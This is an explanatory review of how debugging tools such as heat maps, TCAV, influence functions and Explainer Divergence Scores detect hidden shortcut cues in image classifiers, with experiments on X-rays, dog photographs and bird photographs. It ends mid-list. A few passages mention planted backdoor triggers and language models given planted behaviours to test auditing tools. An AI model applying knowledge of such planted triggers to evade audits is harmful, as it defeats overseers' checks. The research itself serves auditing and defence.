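# How model debugging tools perform on failures that are not visible in the input

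## What a failure not visible in the input is, and how debugging tools are tested on it

An image classifier is a program that learns to sort pictures into categories from examples that people have labelled. It can learn rules that nobody wanted. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe networks that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach, because grass was a good enough sign of a cow in the training photographs. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Grass is easy to spot in a photograph once someone thinks to look for it. In a hidden failure, the model relies on a cue that its users do not see or suspect when they look at the inputs.

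A debugging tool is any method meant to help a person find out what a model relies on or where it fails. Researchers have built many such tools, often to explain single predictions by highlighting the parts of an image that mattered. Since about 2019, experiments have tested whether these explanations or other tests reveal hidden failures.

### A cue in the file format

GenImage, a large benchmark for detectors of AI-generated pictures, pairs photographs with the output of eight image generators. The photographs are JPEG files, which discard some detail and leave faint traces of the compression. The generated pictures are PNG files, which discard nothing. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, trained a standard network on GenImage. It distinguished real pictures from generated ones almost perfectly as long as the test pictures came from the generator it had trained on.

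A further test checked how much of this was due to the file format. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney was given uncompressed photographs from another collection and classed 80.45% of them as real. It classed 94.84% of the same photographs as real after light JPEG compression, and 100% after heavy compression. Photographs contain no traces of a generator for compression to remove, so the compression itself must have changed the detector's classifications.

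The flaw persisted after it was discovered. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, still had to correct for it in images from GenImage. Their detectors are not trained on real and fake pairs, and the correction barely changed their ordinary scores. It mainly changed how robust to compression they appeared. In one corpus that *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines, the real and generated files differ so consistently that a program could sort them from the file header alone.

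### Why the test score misses it

Developers usually split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts contain the same cues in the same proportions. The test score estimates how often the model is right on data of that kind. Two rules that agree on such data therefore get the same score, however much they differ on other data.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by at least three features: outline, number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. The network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance once the shapes moved. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports the same problem in fake-news and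 sarcasm detection, where the shortcut was text length and an ordinary train-test split could not reveal it.

Test data from another source can expose a model's reliance on an irrelevant cue only if the cue stops being predictive there. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on chest X-rays, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The drop exposed a problem, but some irrelevant cues, such as how the patient was positioned, carried over to the new hospitals, so part of the remaining performance may have been spurious too. A drop in the score also doesn't show which cue the model used. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that people often discover such flaws "manually by chance or intuition".

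### Four senses of "not visible"

Researchers use "not visible" for at least four different situations, and a tool that copes with one of them may be useless in another.

The cue may be too faint for people to see, as with compression traces and many frequency shortcuts. A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies (rates at which brightness alternates across a picture) that is enough for a model to recognise a class. Networks can also predict a patient's race from medical scans, such as X-rays, in which experts see no sign of it.

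The feature that causes a failure may be spread over the whole image. Overall brightness, a colour tint and an artistic style are all easy to see, but they have no specific location. Experiments with planted brightness changes and planted styles study this kind of failure.

The cause of a failure may be visible in the input but unsuspected. Examples include a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray and the biases that participants in user studies have to find. Texture bias, a tendency to classify by surface pattern instead of outline, also fits, because anyone can see an animal's fur but few people suspected how much weight networks gave it. Blurred backgrounds are harder to classify because they fall between unsuspected causes and faint ones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, call the blur "non-visible",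 though a person told to look for it could presumably see it.

A failure may also depend on a cue that is absent from the inputs the user has. The standard case is a planted trigger. For example, an attacker can train a model to change its answer whenever a certain sticker appears, and the user can't discover this by looking at pictures without the sticker.

A cue can be hidden in several ways at once. Compression traces are faint and spread out, while a planted style is spread out and missing from clean data. A well-known set of 24 altered ImageNet models includes several kinds of hidden cue.

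### What the tools take in and put out

Feature attribution takes a model, one input and one output class, and returns a score for each part of the input. Drawn over a picture, the scores make a heat map. The methods differ in what they count as importance. Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for the class and $x_i$ for one pixel. The plain gradient method reports $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the picture with random noise added, which gives a tidier map. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference picture $x'$, often plain black, fades the real picture in, and adds up the gradients on the way:

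$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. A pixel that matches the reference always scores zero, however the model uses it.

Grad-CAM takes the grids of activity in a late layer of the network, weights each grid by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds them into a coarse map. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. LIME hides random patches of the picture, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear formula with one weight per patch. SHAP uses a method from game theory to credit each part of the input with its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

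Each of these numbers describes some mathematical property of the model. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that concluding "this part mattered" from such a property needs separate justification. Heat maps also rely on a person to recognise the cue in the coloured region. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this with a tool that ranks image regions by importance over a whole test set. It then compares the ranking for the suspect model with the ranking for a model trained to predict a possible shortcut, such as the patient's sex. A person doesn't have to see the cue in the image but must still think of sex as a possible shortcut.

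Concept methods score a property instead of a place. The usual one, TCAV, takes a class, a set of pictures that show some property, such as stripes, and a set that do not. It finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, and reports how often a step in that direction raises the class score. A cue without a location is no obstacle in principle, but the user has to come up with the property first. (Some variants propose candidate properties themselves.)

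Influence functions rank the training examples by their effect on the model's error on one test example. The user then looks for something the top-ranked examples have in common.

A counterfactual is an input altered in one respect to see whether the output changes. Some tools generate candidate counterfactuals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to redraw X-rays of patients without COVID-19 as if they had it, and the reverse. The redrawn images had different lungs, as expected, but often also different markers for the left and right side of the body. In an intervention test of whether these markers affected the classifier's predictions, the researchers swapped them between real X-rays by hand. The predictions moved significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

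Image synthesis tools search for a picture or patch that triggers a target output from a model, without needing a dataset. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) favours them because tools that depend on a dataset can only show how a model handles features already in that dataset. However, a person has to interpret the strange pictures that synthesis produces.

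Grouping tools sort a model's errors or heat maps into clusters and leave the user to work out what the members of each cluster share. The clusters tend to reflect the most conspicuous pattern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) ran SpRAy, which clusters heat maps, on tissue slides where the cue was the colour cast of one hospital's images. A few slides also had a black bar across them, which interfered with the clustering, and SpRAy did not find the colour cast.

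### Planting a cue to get a known answer

Suppose a heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray. The model may be using something there, or the heat map may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the X-ray. Zhou and colleagues say that in natural data, the correlations a tool should find are unknown by definition. Asking people whether a map looks sensible doesn't help, because the model may not reason as they do. Deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input and checking whether the prediction changes is a better test, but it can also mislead. If either of two cues is enough for the model, deleting one doesn't change the prediction, so the cue wrongly appears irrelevant.

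Researchers plant a cue in the data and test the tools on it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), for example, pastes pictures of clothing from ten classes onto photographic backgrounds and adds a coloured patch, a telltale background or a tint over the whole image as the cue. The cue matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. One test set keeps that link, and in the other the cue is random, so a model that relies on the cue should do worse on the second set.

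Planting a cue does not guarantee that the model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, notes that a model may exploit only some of the spurious correlations in its data. Zhou and colleagues found an example in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds whose backgrounds predicted the label. A model trained on it could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so nobody could say that a debugging tool should identify the background.

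Adebayo and colleagues directly measure whether a model relies on the cue. They take inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the target class, add the cue, and count how often the prediction switches to that class. They classify a model as reliant if it switches more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switches less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. Zhou and colleagues instead limit how well the rest of the input can predict the label. In a dataset with two labels, they keep each example's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a model that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. They then add a cue that follows the new labels. A model that clearly exceeds this accuracy must be using the cue.

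Finding a cue in a network's internal activity is weaker evidence than either. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment in which Zhang suppressed information about the hospital in a model of tissue slides. The score for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579 (0.5 is guessing), while the score for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The model had encoded the hospital, but its disease detection hardly depended on that information.

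When testers plant a cue in a known region of an image, they can score a heat map by adding up its values inside that region and dividing by the total. A good map should score close to 1. If the cue covers the whole image, every map scores 1, so the score can't distinguish good maps from bad ones in the case where it is most needed.

### Confirming, finding and staying silent

"Detecting a shortcut" can mean three different tasks, and Adebayo and colleagues have a separate measure for each.

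When confirming, the user already suspects a cue and has inputs that contain it. The measure compares the tool's explanation with one that marks only the cue.

In the finding task, the user does not suspect a problem. Adebayo and colleagues take a normal model and one that relies on the cue, run both on inputs without the cue, and compare the explanations. If the explanations look alike, the user gets no warning. This is a harsh version of the task because the user also has no pictures that contain the cue. Someone who has such pictures but doesn't know what to look for is better off.

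A tool should not mark a cue that the model ignores. This test gives the normal model inputs that contain the cue, and marking the cue counts as a false alarm. A tool that only traced whatever stands out in a picture could do well at confirming a visible tag but would fail this test.

### How far planted cues can stand in for natural ones

A planted cue may be easier to find than a natural one because the model has learned it more strongly. Casper and colleagues raise this concern about their own benchmark, citing *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* assumes, rather than measures, that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and builds a defence on that assumption. Casper and colleagues' figures suggest that a cue's strength depends on how it is planted. Their patches and styles changed the output as intended in 82% to 100% of validation pictures,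 but everyday objects used as triggers, such as a fork, did so in only 31% to 43%.

Studies of language models provide more direct evidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models that researchers trained on narrow material to give them a peculiar belief or habit. The difference in internal activity before and after that training revealed what the training was about, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed this trace. In *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) likewise found that how a behaviour was planted strongly affected whether auditing tools uncovered it.

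If planted cues are the easier target, missing them is strong evidence against a tool, while finding them is only weak evidence that it works. Casper and colleagues, however, think it is unclear how much a poor result should count against a tool, because they used only twelve triggers and a multiple-choice survey.

The researcher also decides what counts as hidden. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would recognise and left out imperceptible ones, because people had to judge the results. Even *SPELUNKA* (2026), a tool for finding unanticipated associations, includes a well-known bias in its validation, the link between water birds and watery backgrounds in a standard dataset.

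Natural cues can also be spread across many features, so that deleting one feature does not remove the cue. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which the name of a single news agency appears in 99.2% of the real articles. Deleting the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles lowered the classifiers' score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, and deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left it at 0.926. The remaining cue was house style, which was spread throughout the text. The classifiers ranked true and false claims barely better than chance on an independent set of political claims.

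## Blurred backgrounds and hospital tags: can tools find a cue nobody told the user about?

Researchers have used explanation tools to expose several well-known shortcuts. In 2016, for example, they used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But people often struggled when they had to find a model's flaws with such tools. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the successes often came from researchers who already knew or suspected the cue. In 2022 they tested how well the tools work when the user doesn't know or suspect it.

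In one example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis on knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022), a thesis, describes her two options. She can list cues the model might be using and test each one, which works only if the right cue is on the list and the tool doesn't raise false alarms. Or she can look at explanations of ordinary X-rays and hope that something looks wrong.

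### Three tasks and three planted cues

The experiments used three image datasets. The first had 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which the model had to sort into five stages of development from infancy to after puberty. The second had 5,778 training X-rays of knees, graded from 0 to 4 for osteoarthritis. The third had photographs of ten dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues trained a small six-layer network and ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and repeated each training run from five random starting points.

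The planted cue was a hospital tag (the letters "MGH"), a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Each cue was added to images from only one class. In the hand X-rays this was usually the pre-puberty class, so a model could recognise that class without using the bones.

The blur is the cue that the authors call non-visible. In a dog photograph it looks like ordinary camera focus, so even a careful viewer who sees it has little reason to suspect it. With only one cue of this kind, the experiment can't separate the effect of faintness from other peculiarities of blur. (Zhou and colleagues, in their bird photographs, varied how visible the cue was.)

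All three cues occupy a known part of the picture, so the researchers could draw the heat map that a perfect tool should produce for a model that uses only the cue. They used this map as the ground truth.

### Which models count as relying on the cue

Before testing any tool, Adebayo and colleagues checked that the models had learned the cue. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model predicts for picture $x$, $c(x)$ for the same picture with the cue added, and $j$ for the class that had the cue in training. The spurious score is

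$$P\big(f(c(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

the probability that adding the cue moves a picture into class $j$ when the model had put it somewhere else. The cut-offs for a "spurious model" (above 0.85) and a "normal model" (below 0.1 for every cue and class) are far apart, so the tools only had to tell apart clear cases. "Normal" is also a limited label: Adebayo and colleagues point out that such a model may still rely on some other cue in the data that they did not test.

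The spurious score is an intervention test that needs no explanation tool. An engineer who suspected the tag could paste it onto a few hundred X-rays and count how many predictions changed. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* has a similar check that doesn't require adding the cue to any input. It collects real training examples that contain the suspected cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue usually accompanies, and tests whether the model predicts that usual label more often on them than on examples without the cue. Since a suspected cue can be checked directly in these ways, an explanation tool would be most useful for suggesting which cue to check.

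### What each measure compares

The measures for confirming, finding and staying silent are called known-signal detection, cause for concern and false alarm. Each compares explanations from different combinations of model and input, and false alarm has two versions.

| Measure | Explanation tested | Compared with | A good tool scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, input with the cue | Ground truth | High |
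| Cause for concern | Spurious model, input without the cue | Normal model, same input | Low |
| False alarm | Normal model, input with the cue | Spurious model, same input | Low |
| False alarm against ground truth | Normal model, input with the cue | Ground truth | Low |

The cause for concern measure applies to an engineer who doesn't know about the cue. It favors the tools in one respect, because it compares the defective model's explanation with a normal model's. The engineer has only the defective model's explanation, and could easily miss a difference that would be obvious side by side.

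For heat maps, the comparison uses the structural similarity index, SSIM. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) describes it as a combination of three comparisons, of luminance, contrast and structure, with 1 for identical images and 0 for no structural similarity. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula as

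$$\mathrm{SSIM} = L \times S,\qquad L = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2},\qquad S = \frac{k_2 + 2\,v_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is a patch's average value, $v$ is its variance, and $v_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the possible range of values. The factor $L$ compares the patches' overall brightness, and $S$ is large when the two patches are light and dark in the same places.

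Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They justify this scale by noting that two unrelated natural images score below 0.005, but it is still a rule of thumb. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* instead uses a single threshold of 0.5. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier paper that used SSIM to compare heat maps, cautions that researchers are still working out how to quantify human visual perception. Two maps with a score of 0.6 may therefore not look alike to a radiologist.

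TCAV and influence functions don't produce pictures, so the authors compared their outputs with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes two sets of numbers, such as the concept scores from two models, and finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_t |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|$$

$F_1(t)$ and $F_2(t)$ are the shares of the first and second sets that lie at or below $t$. If chance alone would produce a $D$ this large less than 5% of the time, the test counts the two sets as different. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect one.

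### Heat maps and the hospital tag

The study tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. These are the average scores for the hand X-rays:

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
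| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against ground truth | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

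When the model relied on the tag and the picture contained it, the maps resembled the ground truth fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.81. But maps for models that ignored the tag also resembled it, scoring 0.46 to 0.61, so a user who already suspects the tag could wrongly conclude that a model relies on it. Other experiments have found the same problem with watermarks that a model ignores.

On the dog photographs, the known-signal score barely differed between a normal model and one that relied on the tag. The score measures how closely a map matches a drawing of the tag alone. With gradient maps, the normal model scored slightly higher (0.76 versus 0.71). With the other three methods, the model that relied on the tag scored higher, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. A user who saw the tag highlighted in one of these maps would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

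On the tag, Guided Backprop had the highest score on every measure in all three tasks, including the ones where a high score is bad. This may be because its maps depend heavily on the picture and only weakly on what the model has learned. Adebayo reports in his thesis that they barely change when someone resets the weights in a network's upper layers. A method that mostly traced edges would mark a high-contrast tag whether or not the model used it. But Binder and colleagues argue that even a faithful map should partly survive the resetting, because the lower layers already determine much of what a network can respond to. They also covered the highest-scoring regions with a blurred copy of the picture and tracked the effect on the prediction, and Guided Backprop did clearly better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

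The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For three of the methods they lie between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the authors' scale, so the two models' maps of ordinary X-rays looked rather different. The authors conclude that the maps give no sign of an unknown tag, although this difference could be read as a warning.

They may well be right, because a low score can also come from noise. If two maps are uncorrelated, $v_{AB}$ is zero and the factor $S$ shrinks to $k_2/(k_2 + v_A + v_B)$. Binder and colleagues use this to show that noisy maps can get very low SSIM scores whatever the models are doing, and gradient maps are known to be noisy. Interpreting a score of 0.37 requires knowing how similar the maps are for two normal models that differ only in their random starting point. If those maps also score about 0.37, the engineer gets no warning.

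### Heat maps and the blur

With the blur, known-signal detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand X-rays. It was between 0.13 and 0.31 on the knees and at most 0.35 on the dogs. Even a user who suspected the blur and had blurred pictures to test would have got little confirmation from the maps.

Known-signal detection changed for the blur, but the cause-for-concern result did not reverse. Cause for concern was a little lower for the blur than for the tag in ten of the twelve combinations of method and task, but in the same general range. The paper's wording is misleading on this point. It reports that the cause-for-concern measure gives no sign of an unknown tag or stripe, then says that this finding "reverses" for the blur, which taken literally would mean the maps do warn of an unknown blur.

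The abstract also calls the tools ineffective for unknown cues, "especially" non-visible ones. The heat-map scores don't support the "especially". Although the blur was harder to confirm than the tag, it was no harder to find on the measure designed for unknown cues.

The appendix contains a further inconsistency. A separate table for the hand X-ray models that relied on the blur lists similarities to the ground truth of 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 for the four methods. If these are also known-signal detection scores, they contradict the low ones and would mean that the maps found the blur about as well as the tag. The paper does not reconcile the two sets. The low scores are probably the intended ones because they fit the paper's conclusions, but the evidence on blur is weaker than the evidence on the tag.

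Part of the drop may also come from the shape of the ground truth, which is a small patch for the tag and the whole background for the blur. A model could detect blur from a few places where a sharp edge should be. An accurate map of that model would mark only those places, so it would score badly against a ground truth that covers the whole background.

The false-alarm scores for blur, around 0.5, also need to be interpreted with care. They measure how similar a normal model's map is to a spurious model's map on the same blurred picture. Since the spurious model's map hardly resembles the ground truth, a normal model's map can be similar to it without marking the blur at all.

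### TCAV and influence functions

TCAV needs a list of concepts. For the hand X-rays, the researchers used six parts of the hand that radiologists examine when judging a child's age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and collected 325 annotated images for each. They also made concepts from the planted cues. To guard against chance results, they fitted each concept's direction in the network 100 times.

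TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur, when the cue was on the list of concepts. When the list contained only anatomical concepts, the test found no significant difference between normal and spurious models for any cue. Any drop in the scores for wrists and finger joints, which might be expected if a model relies on the tag instead of the bones, was too small for the test to detect. The engineer would therefore have to think of the tag herself and add it to the list.

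Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV raises fewer false alarms than heat maps, because it did not indicate that the normal models relied on the cues. Their false-alarm measure does not clearly support this conclusion. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference between the explanations being compared, and under this measure similar explanations are a bad result. They also mention a test of average scores, and their conclusion may depend mainly on that.

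ACE, an automatic variant of TCAV, could in principle find a cue without the user having to think of it first. It cuts pictures into segments, groups similar segments, and treats each group as a concept, so it can only find cues that the segmentation isolates. In testing, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Influence functions estimate how the error on a test example $z_t$ would change if a training example $z_i$ counted for slightly more:

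$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

The gradients measure how the error $\ell$ on each example changes with the model's weights $\theta$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large network, and the estimates can be inaccurate for deep ones, so the researchers trained a simple linear model to imitate the network and ranked the training examples for that model. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the rankings apply to a close copy of the network.

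This method gave the study's clearest positive result on blur. When the model relied on a cue in the test picture, more of the top-ranked training pictures also contained that cue. This held for the tag, the stripes and the blur. The user would still have to choose a blurred test picture and notice that the top-ranked training pictures were also blurred.

A common quality check for such rankings would have misled her. It measures the share of top-ranked training examples from the same class as the test example, on the theory that a sound model should treat members of a class as similar. In the spurious models this share went up. All the training pictures with the cue belonged to one class, so a ranking dominated by the cue scored high, which made the defective model look better.

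### Two hundred people rate a dog-breed classifier

Similarity scores don't show whether a person would notice a problem, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's output with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or no explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one that the model might rely on spurious signals. The median ratings were as follows.

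| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any of the tools, giving it a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV gives a score for a named property, so someone who has heard about a possible cue can check the score for that cue.

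The tools still helped the uninformed group a little. People without an explanation gave the spurious model a 4, the same as the normal one. People with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave it a 3, one point below the normal model, so the explanations made them less confident in it, though not enough to reject it. Influence functions seem to have made people doubtful in general, since both models got a 3. The paper marks the ratings for the spurious model as statistically significant with all three tools.

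Informing participants did not widen the gap between the two models' ratings. With TCAV, it lowered both ratings by one point, so the rejection could partly reflect greater caution towards any model. These ratings are medians on a five-point scale, which is too coarse for a one-point difference to be strong evidence. Informed participants without an explanation preferred the spurious model, 4 to 3. They had only the predictions to judge by. In an earlier study of 54 people, described in Adebayo's thesis, participants relied mainly on a model's predictions even when they had heat maps.

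### Explainer Divergence Scores

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), the main published reply, came out the same year. It objects that the three measures are very hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of tool. An SSIM of 0.4 between heat maps and a failed significance test on concept scores are not in the same units, so nobody can say which tool did better.

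They demonstrate the problem with artificial explanations whose quality they control. Their toy task uses hearts and ovals, with a stripe as the planted cue. The ideal heat map for a spurious model marks the stripe, or the place where it would be in pictures of the affected class that lack it. The ideal map for a normal model marks the shape. These maps should give a clear warning in the affected class, yet their cause-for-concern score was 0.991, which suggests that the two models' explanations are almost identical. Maps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the same measure and 0.965 on known-signal detection, where the ideal maps scored 1.000.

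The formula allows noise to score almost 1 or, as Binder and colleagues showed, close to 0. When the variances are much larger than $k_2$, uncorrelated maps score near 0, and when they are much smaller, $k_2$ dominates and the score approaches 1. Differences in how the maps were scaled therefore probably explain the conflicting results. Treating 0.4 as weak and 0.75 as high is also unreliable unless everyone prepares their maps in the same way.

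Explainer Divergence Scores replace the similarity measure with a trained classifier. Cardozo and colleagues train 100 models that rely on a planted cue and 100 that do not, each from a different random start. A second network, which stands in for the user, learns to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on the cue. It trains on explanations from 140 of the models, and the score is its accuracy on explanations from the other 60, 30 of each kind, for pictures it has never seen. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the tool produces, so the scores for heat maps, influential examples and concepts are comparable.

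The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average error in bits would be

$$1 - D_{JS}(X_{\text{spurious}}, X_{\text{normal}}),$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. The trained classifiers were usually not good enough for this equation to hold, so the authors report plain accuracy. On the toy task, accuracy was 0.823 for the ideal heat maps and 0.512 for the noise, which is the distinction that SSIM had missed.

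They then tested Integrated Gradients, TracIn (an influence method) and CME (a concept method) on two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes. The planted cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture.

| Tool | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Rendered 3D scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| TracIn | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
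| CME | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All the scores were above 0.5. The noise was detectable even though it has no location for a heat map to highlight. Its score with Integrated Gradients was 0.717 on the flat shapes, the lowest of the three cues, and 0.987 on the 3D scenes.

On the 3D scenes, the classifier identified the kind of model with an accuracy of at least 0.98, even when given a heat map for a picture that lacked the cue and came from a class that never had it. Cardozo and colleagues write that these maps show no obvious signal that a person could use.

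### Can a person use what the classifier finds?

Both papers can be right. Adebayo and colleagues found that people with explanations did not reject a model that relied on a cue they did not know about, but Cardozo and colleagues found that the explanations still contain information about the cue.

The engineer with the X-ray model can't get this information. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, each labeled by whether it relied on the cue, and she has only one model. Anyone able to build such a collection would already have to know the cue, and could simply measure the spurious score. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate set of models for each cue, so their results don't establish that a classifier trained on squares and stripes would detect a blur. Testing this would be useful, because a detector that worked on cues absent from its training could warn someone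 who suspected nothing.

Even then it would give only a yes or no. A warning that the model relies on something it shouldn't is helpful, but the engineer would still have to find the tag. The result also might not reflect reliance. One group of models trained on altered pictures and the other on clean ones, and altered pictures may leave traces in a network's heat maps that have little to do with how much it uses the cue. Near-perfect accuracy on unrelated classes makes this a real possibility.

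Recent work suggests that finding the cue is still the bottleneck. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for correcting a model that uses a shortcut. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, but most methods of either kind need labels showing which training pictures contain the cue. To test these methods without that knowledge, Delzer and Bender ran them once with the true labels and once with labels obtained by clustering heat maps with SpRAy. They know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand, but SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the link between cue and class.

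Another approach is to have other models describe the explanations in words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, extract the stretches of sound that best explain a classifier's decisions and have several audio-language models caption them. A language model then lists the concepts that recur in the captions, and a person checks the list for anything that shouldn't matter. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, which removes the main obstacle that Adebayo and colleagues identified for TCAV. However, the method can only find a cue that is in the recordings and that the captioning models describe. It is well suited to finding an unexpected sound, but a faint change in recording quality, the nearest audio equivalent of a blurred background, may never appear in a caption.

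## Bird photographs and beer reviews in which only a planted change predicts the label

Adebayo and colleagues trained their models first and then checked whether each relied on the planted cue. Zhou and colleagues instead altered the training data so that a model could reach a high score only by using the cue. They did this with bird photographs and beer reviews, and measured how much of each explanation fell on the part of the input the model must have used.

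### Shuffling the labels

For the photographs, they trained a classifier on a standard bird collection and picked the four pairs of species that it confused most. They then collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr, 100 of them for testing. Each model had to tell two species apart, usually similar ones such as the common tern and Forster's tern.

Before training, the researchers shuffled the labels, keeping each one with probability $r$, and altered the photographs to match the new labels. In the main experiments, they made the same kind of change to every photograph with a positive label and left the negative ones unchanged.

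With $r = 0.5$, a common tern is as likely to be labeled "Forster's tern" as "common tern", so the bird contains no information about the label, and a model that ignores the planted change will be right half the time on average. With $r = 0.8$, such a model could be right at most 80% of the time.

A model could still beat these limits by luck on a small test set. For one pair of species there are 200 test photographs. At $r = 0.5$, the probability that a model gets at least $k$ of them right without using the change is

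$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{n=k}^{200} \binom{200}{n}\, 0.5^{200}$$

A model that guesses between two equally likely labels on 200 examples has about a 9% chance of getting at least 110 right and about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 120 right. The chance of getting at least 190 right, an accuracy of 95%, is around $10^{-44}$. Since only the planted change predicts the label, a model that scores 95% must be using it, and no intervention test is needed to establish this.

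The five changes imitate accidents that can happen when people collect pictures:

- a blur outside a central circle
- a dimmed centre
- a colour shift in a vertical stripe
- random pixels in a vertical stripe
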